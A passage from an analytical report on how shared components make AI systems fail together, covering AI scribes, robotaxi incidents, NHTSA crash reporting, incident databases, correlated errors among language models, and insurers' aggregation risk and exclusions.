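To measure the overlap, Fox and colleagues sorted the errors into 11 broad types. At least one product failed in 330 of the 1,562 possible combinations of a consultation and an error type (142 × 11), and two or three failed in 45 of those 330. The researchers did not calculate how many shared failures to expect by chance. As a rough estimate, if the three products had failed independently and equally often, and at least one had failed in 330 combinations, two or more would have failed together in about 26.

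The observed 45 is 1.7 times as many, but this is weak evidence of a shared component because some consultations would be hard for any scribe. After a telephone call, for example, any of the products could record an examination that never happened.

Other comparisons found a similar pattern. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven products on eight standard consultations and found that omissions were the most common error. All six products in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* also left out words or information. Any summary has to leave something out, so products developed separately could easily share this weakness.

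Vendors seldom disclose the models underlying their scribes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* explains that the models are proprietary and vary between products, so evaluators can judge only the output. Fox and colleagues could not even get version numbers for their three scribes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* is an exception, identifying one of its two anonymous products as using OpenAI's GPT-4o. If more studies identified the models, researchers could check whether products with the same model make the same errors more often than products with different ones.

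### How a wrong target differs from a faulty model

Comparing the algorithm's predictions with actual costs won't reveal that cost is the wrong target, and running it again on the same patient would normally give the same score. Whisper's fault is easier to expose, provided the clinic hasn't deleted the recording, because a person can compare the transcript with the recording or transcribe it twice and look for sentences that change.

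The two faults also affect people differently. The cost target puts the same group at a disadvantage wherever a health system uses it. A Black patient who scores too low with one vendor would probably score too low with another that also predicts costs, a homogeneous outcome. Whisper's fabricated sentences are more random. People who pause often are at higher risk, but Whisper may add a false sentence when it transcribes a recording once and none when it transcribes the same recording again.

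OpenAI can correct Whisper in its own service, and the December 2023 retest suggests it partly did. The correction doesn't automatically reach copies that other developers already run, or models they trained on Whisper's transcripts. The models that predict cost have no central copy to correct, so each vendor would have to fix its own.

Both faults cause repeated failures over months and across many clinics. In San Francisco and Wuhan, so many cars stopped in one evening that the failure was obvious. A low risk score or a false sentence in a note looks ordinary, and researchers found the pattern only by comparing thousands of records.

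## How do investigators establish a shared cause, and what do the records omit?

When two cars hit the same pickup, or several hospitals get poor warnings from the same model, the resemblance is only a reason to look for a shared cause. To establish one, investigators have to find out what the failing systems had in common and show that the failures depended on it. Much of the information they need is in company logs, and public records contain only part of it.

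### From similar incidents to a cause

Investigators first check that the failures are of the same kind by comparing what each system detected, decided and did. One Waymo car may pass a stopped school bus because its software misclassified the situation, and another because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. A police citation would describe both as the same offence. Comparing the failures in this way removes such false matches, but the remaining failures may still match only because the scene was difficult.

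Investigators next identify the software release, hardware, map and suppliers involved in each failure. This is most useful for ruling out causes, since a release can't have caused incidents that happened before it went out. Finding the same release in every failed car is much weaker evidence, because if the whole fleet runs that release, the cars that didn't fail have it too.

Investigators can then replay the trigger by feeding the same recorded sensor data to the suspect software and to a different version. If only one version fails, the scene alone can't explain the failure. In medicine, Wong and colleagues similarly compared the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same patients.

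A replay of recorded driving can't show how other drivers would have reacted to different software. If the new software brakes a second earlier than the old, the recorded car behind carries on as before. Engineers have to simulate the other drivers from that point, so the result depends on the accuracy of the simulation. A replay can also miss a cause that lies outside the recording. Replaying one car's data from the San Francisco blackout would show the software correctly asking for help at a dark intersection, but not the simultaneous requests from other cars that caused the delay.

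A stronger test is to replace or repair the suspect component and change nothing else. If the failure disappears, it depended on that component, though it may have depended on others too. In San Francisco, either a much larger remote staff or a different stopping rule would probably have prevented the queue. An investigator who tested only one of these changes might blame only the component that was changed. Real updates are harder to interpret because they often change several things at once, as Epic's redesign did.

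Finally, investigators check whether the failure stops in normal use. To judge this, they need to know how often the repaired units encountered the trigger. Suppose a faulty car wrongly passes one in every 1,000 stopped school buses. Even if an update fixed nothing, there would be a 37 percent chance of no incidents in the fleet's next 1,000 encounters with stopped buses (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and a 5 percent chance of none in the next 3,000. Failures can also stop while the fault remains, because the operator keeps its cars away from the trigger, as Waymo did with roads that might flood.

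Usually only the company that built the system has the logs, old releases and simulator needed to do all of this. Outsiders depend on what the company is required to disclose.

### What carmakers and operators must report

In the United States, the main source of reports on automated driving is an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was running at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The rules are stricter for automated driving systems (levels 3 to 5), such as robotaxis, than for level 2 systems, which need an attentive driver.

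| Most serious result of the crash | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the following month | No report |
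| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 version relaxed several rules. Companies previously had one day to report a death, a hospital case or a collision with a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The older version also covered level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, and it required companies to file a report each month even if they had no crashes, which made a missing report easier to notice.

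NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, leaves the reporting thresholds unchanged and estimates that 110 companies will file about 9,574 reports a year. The agency declined to require reports of near misses or fleet mileage. It said these would add to companies' work, and that the order is meant to give early warning of possible defects, not to compare companies. If a crash looks suspicious, the agency can ask for mileage and other details in a follow-up investigation. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

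This is a reasonable defence of a system for finding individual crashes to investigate, but it works less well for shared failures, many of which don't involve a crash. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. Passing a school bus or driving into a closed lane without touching anything doesn't meet this definition, and neither would most of the 1,593 stops during the San Francisco blackout.

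The 2025 damage threshold creates another gap in the records. In Wuhan, videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stationary robotaxis. In an American city, a company would not have to report such collisions if they caused less than $1,000 in damage and hurt nobody. NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but considers reports of minor collisions less useful.

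### What the public crash data leave out

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, with some details removed. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the public files give the month and year of a crash but not the day. This protects people's privacy, but readers can't use the dates to tell ten failures in one evening from ten spread over a month. The agency adds one code that links reports of the same crash and another that links crashes of the same vehicle, but it does not describe a code for crashes with the same trigger or faulty component. If the two Phoenix collisions with the towed pickup happened today, they would probably appear as two separate crashes in the same month.

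The files are also a poor guide to software versions. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) shows that the previous form had separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions. The current order refers to a single "automation feature version", which may be just a trade name, such as BlueCruise, that would not identify the release a car was running. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep this field confidential, along with the crash narrative and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. NHTSA's description of the files doesn't mention training data.

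Suppliers have become harder to trace too. The order applies to component makers such as Mobileye, Bosch and Bendix as well as to carmakers. Under the earlier versions, a carmaker and a supplier might both report the same crash. Now only one has to, unless the other has materially different information. NHTSA found that the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. But researchers studying shared components could have used a supplier's reports to connect crashes involving different brands.

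The number of reports from each company is also misleading. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so NHTSA cannot convert the counts into rates. The counts also depend on how each carmaker hears of crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, points out that Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when federal investigators called.

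Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed this collection to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA kept its existing rule, which requires a company to report once it receives information from any source but does not require it to look for crashes.

### What investigators can demand

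NHTSA has the legal power to obtain the software versions, mileage and logs that the public files lack. It can order any person to answer specific questions, and it can open a defect investigation into incidents that did not involve a crash. After a company files a recall, the agency can open a recall query to check whether the remedy works, as it did with Waymo's school-bus recall.

The agency also considers owner complaints and press reports. In July 2026 it wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found a "clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). It had documented cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares and traffic cones. The pattern is evidence of similar failures across the industry, but the letter's description of it doesn't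 establish that the cars shared a component.

NHTSA has other ways to get information before cars go into service, but these are changing. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles and make them more transparent. A month later, NHTSA allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy cars that do not meet some federal standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a condition under which NHTSA issues operating authorisations that can expand as the technology matures. This could let the agency ask for evidence before a fault reaches a larger fleet, though it covers only one company.

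For most companies, the crash order remains the main source of crash data. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) calls it the only current mechanism that gives NHTSA timely, mandatory data on such incidents. NHTSA's older early-warning reports can't replace it because manufacturers file them quarterly, only some deaths and injuries qualify, and the reports don't identify vehicles with automated driving.

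The NTSB investigates selected accidents in depth and can reconstruct what a car's sensors detected, but it can only recommend changes. Its reconstructions depend on what data the car saved. After the Ford crashes, NTSB (2026) told the transport secretary that no federal rule required such cars to record the necessary data. It has recommended requirements for recording crash data and for automatically notifying someone of a crash. Without the recordings, investigators may be able to establish that two cars failed in the same way, but not that the same part of the software was responsible.

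The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. Unlike NHTSA's order, the rule for manufacturers can cover a malfunction that caused no injury or damage.

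Someone has to notice a malfunction before it can be reported. A stalled robotaxi is easy to notice because it blocks a street, but an X-ray that the software left unmarked looks the same whether or not the software missed a tumour. A radiologist who does find the tumour may treat the software's error as an ordinary miss. Comparing products on the same patients therefore gives better evidence of shared weaknesses in medical AI than counting complaints would.

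### Public incident databases

Anyone can search databases of AI incidents, which cover cars, hospitals and many other uses. The AI Incident Database collects news and other reports about each incident under one entry. Its editors group cases as "variants" if they have the same causes, harms and AI system as an incident already in the database. Unlike a new incident, a variant does not need to have been reported elsewhere first, so the database can in principle record failures that journalists did not cover.

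Editors can group cases as variants only if they already know that the cases have the same cause, which is what an investigation is supposed to find out. The database also suggests similar incidents by comparing their text. For Epic's sepsis model, it suggests entries on a patient risk score and on IBM's cancer-treatment software, which may share a subject with the model but not a component.

The Epic entry contains six reports and names one hospital, the University of Michigan's, although hundreds had the model. The entry is dated 1 August 2021, about three years after the model came into use, so the date reflects when the problem became public, not when it began.

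The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to generate entries from news articles, and warns that these entries do not represent its official views. One entry, *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan*, attributes the disruption to the AI system's malfunction, although the cause of the stoppage remains unexplained. The entry also lists object detection among the system's tasks. Robotaxis perform this task, but it is not necessarily what failed in Wuhan. A researcher who used this field to count perception failures would therefore include Wuhan without any evidence that the cars had misjudged an object.

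OECD's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Algorithm Fails to Accurately Detect Deadly Infections in Hospitals* has a similar problem with severity. Its summary describes the model as "potentially harming patient care", but the explanation below describes the harm as having happened, and the listed harms include death. The Michigan study did not measure such harm.

### How publicity distorts the record

Databases that depend on the press will overrepresent dramatic failures. Suppose that in one year there are 500 stalls involving a single robotaxi and one evening when 100 robotaxis stop together. If journalists report every mass stoppage but only one in 50 single-car stalls, a database will contain ten single-car stalls and one mass stoppage. Mass stoppages would then make up 9 percent of recorded events, when their true share is 0.2 percent.

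NHTSA's public crash files have almost the opposite bias. They include many minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, but they don't show whether these happened on the same day. They also leave out near misses that could reveal a fault before anyone was hurt. Combining press reports with the crash files would not cancel out their biases, because a mass stoppage without collisions appears only in the press and a run of small collisions may appear only in the crash files.

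Publicity can also increase the number of reports, because police, passengers and doctors are more likely to notice and report failures that resemble a well-known one. A rise in reports may then look like a spreading fault even if the failure rate has stayed the same.

### The fields a study of joint failure needs

Researchers would need seven pieces of information about each case to study shared failures properly. The table shows which of these are available in each of four kinds of public record, using the Epic entry as the example from the AI Incident Database.

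| Field | NHTSA crash files | Recall reports | NTSB investigations | AI Incident Database, Epic entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component and version | Feature name or version, sometimes redacted | Faulty function, sometimes with part or software version | Detailed if the car recorded enough | Product, but no version |
| Trigger | Narrative, sometimes redacted | Usually described | Described in detail | Only in linked articles, if at all |
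| Exposed units | No | No, only units that may have the defect | No | No |
| Failed units | Reportable crashes only | Incidents known to the company | The accidents investigated | One named hospital |
| Time | Month and year | Dates of some incidents | Date, often with a detailed timeline | One date |
| Severity | Highest injury alleged | Often described | Described in detail | Alleged harm |
| Remedy | No | Yes | Recommendations | Only in linked articles |

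Of these records, recall reports come closest to what a study would need, and only they have to describe a remedy. But a company files one only after it decides that a defect exists or a regulator presses it to file. To study both the crashes and the repair, a researcher has to match the crash files to the recall files, which is difficult without the day of the crash or the exact software version.

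All four records omit the number of exposed units. Hospitals can often work this out because they keep records of patients for whom the software worked as well as those for whom it failed. Researchers in Michigan used such records to calculate the share of sepsis cases that Epic's model missed. For driving, the operator would have to search its logs for cars that encountered the same trigger and handled it safely. Waymo's count of more than 7,000 dark signals crossed during the blackout suggests that it can do this.

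## How is aggregation risk estimated for AI?

Public records seldom show how many units encountered the conditions that trigger a failure or which component they shared, so researchers can't yet use them to estimate the correlation between AI failures. Instead, researchers have run groups of models on the same test cases and counted how often they fail together. Insurers need several more estimates to turn such a correlation into a sum of money.

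### Three sources of correlated errors

In February 2025, Li and colleagues at the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler published measurements for three situations in which separate models might err together. Their error correlation measures how closely two models' errors on the same cases match. It also works for models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, where the error is the true value minus the prediction.

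Developers may use the same data but different algorithms. To simulate this, Li and colleagues trained six models on 16,512 records of California house prices and tested them on another 4,128. Every pair of models had positively correlated errors. The correlation was strong (above 0.7) among a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and a generalised additive model.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of everyday objects, using 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. The two tree-based models again made correlated errors, and so did two convolutional networks (neural networks designed for images). But the convolutional networks' errors were only weakly correlated with the other models' errors. Correlations were more widespread among eight language models tuned to judge the tone of financial news. The researchers attribute this to the models' shared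 transformer design.

The experiment tested the models in each comparison on the same cases, so hard cases alone can't explain why similar algorithms agreed more than different ones. This shows that similar algorithms make similar errors. But the experiment had no comparison group of models trained on other data, so it doesn't show how much sharing the data contributed.

Models that share most of their inputs can also make correlated errors. Li and colleagues built eight XGBoost models of house prices, each leaving out a different one of eight inputs. All the models' errors were moderately to strongly correlated, especially among four that each lacked a weak input, such as population or the number of rooms, but kept location and income, the best predictors. By the same logic, two hospitals' risk models could have different lists of inputs and still misjudge the same patients if both relied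 mainly on the same few lab results.

Insurers worry most about the third situation, in which developers tune one foundation model for different tasks. Li and colleagues adapted each of eight pretrained image models to four tasks: recognising everyday objects, types of land in satellite images, handwritten digits and clothing. They did the same with eight language models and four text tasks.

The researchers compared average error rates because a model that reads digits and one that recognises clothing have no test cases in common, so they could not check whether both got the same case wrong. Base models that did well on one image task generally did well on the others, and the two VGG models had lower error rates than the two ResNet models on every task. Among the text tasks, error rates on the three that involved judging sentiment or emotion rose and fell together, while those for sorting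 news by topic followed the pattern less closely.

### Does a shared base model make products fail together?

Li and colleagues conclude that errors in foundation models propagate to the models tuned from them. Their third experiment supports the narrower claim that the choice of base model affects different tasks in similar ways.

Suppose developers use each of three base models to build one product that reads chest X-rays and another that reads skin photographs. The X-ray products have error rates of 5, 10 and 15 percent, and the corresponding skin products have error rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. The two sets of rates are perfectly correlated, but errors in the two products built on the first base model might never spike at the same time. An insurer could learn from the correlation that clients with a poor base model will have more claims on average, but not whether those claims will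 arrive together.

Each correlation in this experiment is also calculated from only eight points, one for each base model. With eight points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7 about one time in 20. The eight image models are four pairs of closely related models, such as VGG16 and VGG19, so they provide less evidence than eight unrelated models would.

A better test would track two products before and after a change to their shared base model, such as a developer update. If both got worse at the same time while similar products on other base models did not, the shared model would be the likely cause.

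The paper's numbers also can't serve as estimates for cars or hospitals. The data come from public benchmarks, such as house prices and tweets, and the researchers chose not to optimise the models' accuracy, which saved computing time and produced more varied errors. For classification tasks they used a correlation measure called φK, which an insurer could not put directly into the variance formula from the start of this report. Li and colleagues describe their work as a starting point and limit their conclusions to the models and data they tested.

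### How often do language models give the same wrong answer?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models, using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer among the questions that both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
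|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Increase if the models have the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if they have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | Not tested |
| Increase if both are well above average in accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

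The random baseline is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten possible answers, while those on Helm have four. The last row is the sum of the study's estimated effects for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Almost every pair agreed more than the baseline predicts, but the baseline is low because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting. People who write multiple-choice questions usually try to include a plausible mistake. If models independently chose the same tempting answer for three-quarters of their errors on a Helm question, and split the rest evenly between the other two wrong answers, a pair would agree 59 percent of the time when both were wrong, even without any shared component. Kim and colleagues observed about the same rate.

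Differences between pairs of models are better evidence, because questions with tempting wrong answers affect all pairs. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more, which fits the idea that shared components cause shared errors. But accuracy affected agreement even between models from different developers, so an insurer can't assume that clients who buy from different companies have independent risks.

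Models sold under different brand names can fail in very similar ways. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Despite the finding about accuracy, better models can have fewer joint failures, because their errors are more alike but less frequent. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on the same 30 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer to half of those, or 15 percent of all questions. If two better models are both wrong on the same 10 percent and give the same wrong answer to 70 percent of those, the figure falls to 7 percent.

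Correlated errors can also make a model look safer than it is. When Kim and colleagues used language models to grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. An insurer that tested a client's model this way could underestimate how often the model fails.

The study also simulated hiring, with 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap does not measure error alone.

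### From a fault to an insurance payment

An error in a model costs an insurer nothing until it becomes a loss that a policy covers. To estimate the payments from a shared fault, an insurer needs five things:

- The probability that the shared component develops a fault during the year.
- The number of clients exposed to the fault.
- The share of those clients in which the fault causes a loss.
- The severity, or cost, of each loss.
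- The policy terms, which determine how much of that cost the insurer pays.

Multiplying the first three gives the average number of claims from shared faults in a year. Multiplying that by the average payment per claim gives the average yearly cost.

Suppose an insurer covers 200 clinics that use AI scribes. A harmful error costs a clinic $600,000, and the policy pays losses above $100,000, up to a maximum payment of $1 million, so the insurer pays $500,000 per claim. If each clinic has an independent 2 percent chance of a claim each year, the insurer can expect four claims a year, costing $2 million in total.

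Now suppose only half of that risk is independent. The other half comes from a speech recogniser used by 160 of the clinics. In one year in 40, an update makes it drop drug allergies from transcripts, which leads to a claim at half of those clinics, or 80 claims. That averages two claims a year, so the overall average is still four.

| | All failures independent | Half the risk from a shared fault |
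|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | 4 | 4 |
| Average payment per year | $2 million | $2 million |
| Ordinary year | About 4 claims, $2 million | About 2 claims, $1 million |
| Bad year | More than 9 claims, or $4.5 million, in fewer than 1 year in 100 | About 82 claims, $41 million, in 1 year in 40 |

With the shared fault, there is a 78 percent chance that ten years will pass without a bad year. An insurer that set its prices from those ten years of claims would charge about half of what it needed.

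The cost of the bad year depends heavily on the share of exposed clinics that suffer a loss. If 5 percent did instead of half, the fault would cause eight claims, and the bad year would cost about $5 million. Benchmark correlations don't supply this share, because it also depends on whether a doctor notices the missing allergy and whether the patient is then given the drug.

Policy terms can protect the insurer without reducing the harm. If the policies capped total payments for any one software fault at $10 million, the insurer would pay about $11 million in the bad year, including the unrelated claims. The 80 clinics would still lose $48 million from the fault and would bear $38 million of it themselves.

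### What insurers can't see

Insurers often know little about how their clients use AI, which makes it hard to count the exposed clients, even though that should be the easiest figure to obtain. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models to insurers, explain that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude but can't easily show what for. A questionnaire can fill some of the gap, but they warn that the answers soon become outdated and may be wrong even when the client is trying to help.

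Such a scan would not distinguish a hospital that uses a language model to draft newsletters from one that uses it to write medication lists. It would therefore overcount the clients exposed to a medical fault. It would also miss clients whose suppliers use the model under another name.

Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six families. One covers physical harm, including failures of perception, and another covers failures in the AI supply chain, which they consider among the most systemic. Crashes caused by a faulty perception module used in several makes of car would belong to both. An insurer that recorded these crashes only as physical harm could miss that the cars shared a supplier.

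Severity is also hard to estimate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives examples of losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for wrong advice by Air Canada's chatbot to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. It attributes the whole range to AI confidently producing false content. That overstates the uncertainty, because Anthropic's case was about using pirated books for training, and an insurer would estimate the two kinds of loss separately.

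Even losses of the same kind can vary widely in size. Laux and colleagues cite a jury award of $243 million against Tesla over one fatal crash in which the driver was using Autopilot. Most of the driving failures in this report caused little or no damage, so the number of failures is a poor measure of their cost.

### Exclusions and silent cover

Many insurers are responding by making it possible to refuse AI claims. According to CSIS, more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests by April. Filing doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

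Which AI failures an insurance exclusion covers depends heavily on its wording. A standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. It might apply to a clinic whose AI scribe invented a drug, but probably not to a hospital using Epic's sepsis model, which calculates a score and generates no text. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could apply to both.

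CSIS reports that product liability and general liability policies generally still cover injuries and property damage caused by defective AI. These are the most relevant losses for cars and hospitals. But insurers wrote many of these policies without AI in mind, so they may already be carrying shared-model risk that they never priced, which the industry calls "silent" exposure.

Clients often can't pass the loss back to the model's developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other developers offer comparable terms. The limit has an exception for some intellectual-property claims, but not for injury or death. Many separate hospitals, companies and insurers would therefore bear the losses from a fault in one foundation model.

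Specialist AI insurance policies are small. CSIS reports maximum cover of $25 million per client from Armilla and $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These limits cap an insurer's loss from any one client, but a hundred clients could still claim for the same fault.

### Gallagher Re's warning

In March 2026 Gallagher Re, a broker of reinsurance (the cover that insurers buy for their own losses), published *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report by Hill and Pocock on gaps in insurance for AI. A critical flaw in one widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of unrelated policyholders at once, according to extracts in The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*.

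Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes how the Gallagher Re report contrasts these failures with natural catastrophes, which have clearer limits in place and time. An insurer worried about hurricanes can limit the number of houses it covers on one coast. A popular AI model may have users in any country or industry, so spreading policies across different places gives the insurer much less protection if the model fails.

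Gallagher Re advised reinsurers to improve their models of correlated risk and set limits on aggregate losses. In June, its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, told Global Reinsurance that insurers want to know how models fail and whether those failures could be correlated across a portfolio. Current evaluations don't test this. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* reports a concern that evaluating models on a narrow set of tests encourages them to behave alike. This could be one reason Kim and colleagues found more similar errors among accurate models, but their study did not test it.

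Others in the industry are more certain. In an announcement from Lockton, Baiju Devani, a cofounder of Armilla, said that AI will create systemic events and that only the timing is in question. Armilla sells AI insurance, as does Testudo, which worked with Gallagher Re on its report. These companies know the market well, but they would also benefit if more businesses became worried enough to buy cover.

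### Is a shared foundation model uninsurable?

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, first dated May 2026) makes the most detailed case that dependence on a few foundation models is a new limit on what insurers can cover. It compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. No product in the sample publicly offered to cover the accumulated losses of many insurers' clients when one model fails.

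They judged this risk against six conditions for insurability. The failure is random from the client's point of view, and clients have little control over it, so cover wouldn't make them much more careless. Its probability can be estimated only roughly, from developers' incident reports. In their view, the other three conditions are not met: losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear bound, and an adequate premium would be more than clients would pay.

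The loss of independence is the strongest part of the argument, but Leung and colleagues overstate it by assuming that every client using a failed model would face a claim at the same time. Clients can share a fault without all suffering a loss. Epic's sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to another, and all 672 Waymo cars in the utility-pole recall had the same fault, though only one is known to have hit a pole.

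An insurer's maximum loss is also bounded, because each policy has a limit. In the clinic example, the shared fault could cost the insurer at most $160 million, or $1 million for each of the 160 exposed clinics. The losses to society may have no such bound, but an insurer can limit its own losses by selling fewer or smaller policies.

The argument about price is harder to settle. Suppose the clinics' insurer must have enough money for its bad year, and investors who supply the money needed beyond average claims want a return of 10 percent a year. Before running costs, the insurer would need to charge each clinic about $11,250 if all failures were independent, and about $29,500 with the shared fault. Average claims are the same in both cases, so the difference is the price of keeping more money available for a rare bad year. Some clinics would refuse to pay it, but it is far below the cost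 of the bad year.

Leung and colleagues expect contracts and backup suppliers to provide the first protection, followed by pools in which similar companies share their losses. Bonds that transfer the risk to investors would need an agreed trigger for payment, and none exists yet. Outages might be a poor trigger, because a developer's long outage could cost its customers little, while a subtle error could cost them a great deal without any outage. Government support would probably come last, but CSIS wants Congress to prepare it now, modeled on existing schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism.

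Leung and colleagues say that if a major model failed and caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market, the correlation problem would be smaller than they think. They have no data on the frequency or cost of claims, so for now they base their conclusion on the structure of the market.

### A clinical model with an unmeasured correlation

*Insurability of Correlated Ontological Failure* (2026), a paper posted in August without peer review, applies the same reasoning to medicine. It concerns deliberate attacks that exploit medical coding to distort how clinical AI represents patients' conditions. Its simulation used 1,000 artificial patients and 100 runs.

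In a simulation, a coordinated attack on several points produced 1.55 times the error of an attack on one point. A small distortion that grew slowly produced a total error of 2.94, compared with 0.31 from accidental drift. These figures describe how severe an attack might be within the simulation, but not how often anyone would attempt one.

The paper then argues that attacks at different sites would cause correlated losses because the sites rely on similar coding and billing processes. This is plausible, since billing data also contributed to the problems with Epic's first sepsis model and the algorithm that predicted patients' costs. But the paper calls the correlation "a directional prediction, not a measured result" and leaves measuring it to a later study.

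The conclusion depends on the missing correlation between losses at different sites. If it were 0.1, an insurer could never reduce the relative uncertainty of its losses below about 32 percent of the level for one site, however many sites it covered, which would be a serious problem. If it were 0.01, the limit would be 10 percent, which might be manageable.

### The case that the risk is manageable

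Some specialists think insurers can manage the risk with methods they already use for other suppliers. Guy Carpenter's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper from another reinsurance broker, acknowledges that an AI vendor can be a single point of failure for all its customers. But it compares this with the earlier move to cloud computing and calls the added risk "neither intractable nor immeasurable". It advises insurers to ask clients how they develop, test and deploy AI, and what checks they have.

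Guy Carpenter's analysts went further at an actuarial conference the next year, arguing that AI alone did not yet create the kind of single point of failure that catastrophe models are built to capture, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. Two companies that sell such models, CyberCube and Cyence, agreed. They said AI was not yet widespread enough in businesses' operations, and did not affect enough of their revenue, for its failure to cause a catastrophe. They expected AI to make ordinary cyberattacks more frequent and severe.

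This judgement was based on how companies used AI at the time, so wider use could overturn it. CyberCube's view has already changed. In its later report, Laux and colleagues say that thousands of organisations rely on a handful of foundation models, and warn that one flaw or bad update could affect many of them. The earlier judgement was also about cyber insurance, where the typical loss is business interruption, but a robotaxi fleet or a hospital can suffer a serious loss from a model that earns it little revenue.

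Munich Re has sold AI cover called aiSure since 2018. A developer guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Leung and colleagues point out that each guarantee has its own limit, that premiums rise with use, and that regular reports could reveal a cluster of poor results early. These features would help more with a model that gradually gets worse than with a fault that reaches every customer overnight. Munich Re does not publish separate loss figures for aiSure, so outsiders can't tell how well the features have worked.

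## Can past incidents test the estimates?

Researchers can in principle test an insurer's estimate of aggregation risk by comparing it with past incidents. Waymo's recalls, the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan, and the hospital studies may help, but most of these records were not made for such a test and lack some of the necessary numbers.

### What a test needs

Suppose an insurer predicts that 30 percent of the driverless cars that reach a confusing freeway closure will drive into the closed lane. To test this, researchers need the figure in writing before they look at the incidents, or the insurer could adjust it to fit. They need a defined population, such as every overnight closure in California that at least two driverless cars reached in a given year. They must also count the cars that passed safely as well as those that failed, and choose a rule for scoring the prediction.

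A common scoring rule squares the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a safe pass) and averages the results. Lower scores are better. If three cars in ten fail, the insurer's prediction of 30 percent scores 0.21, while a rival's prediction of 10 percent scores 0.25.

This rule would not test the correlation between failures. A forecaster who expected scattered failures and one who expected them in batches would get the same score if both predicted 30 percent overall. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask each forecaster to predict how many cars fail at each closure.

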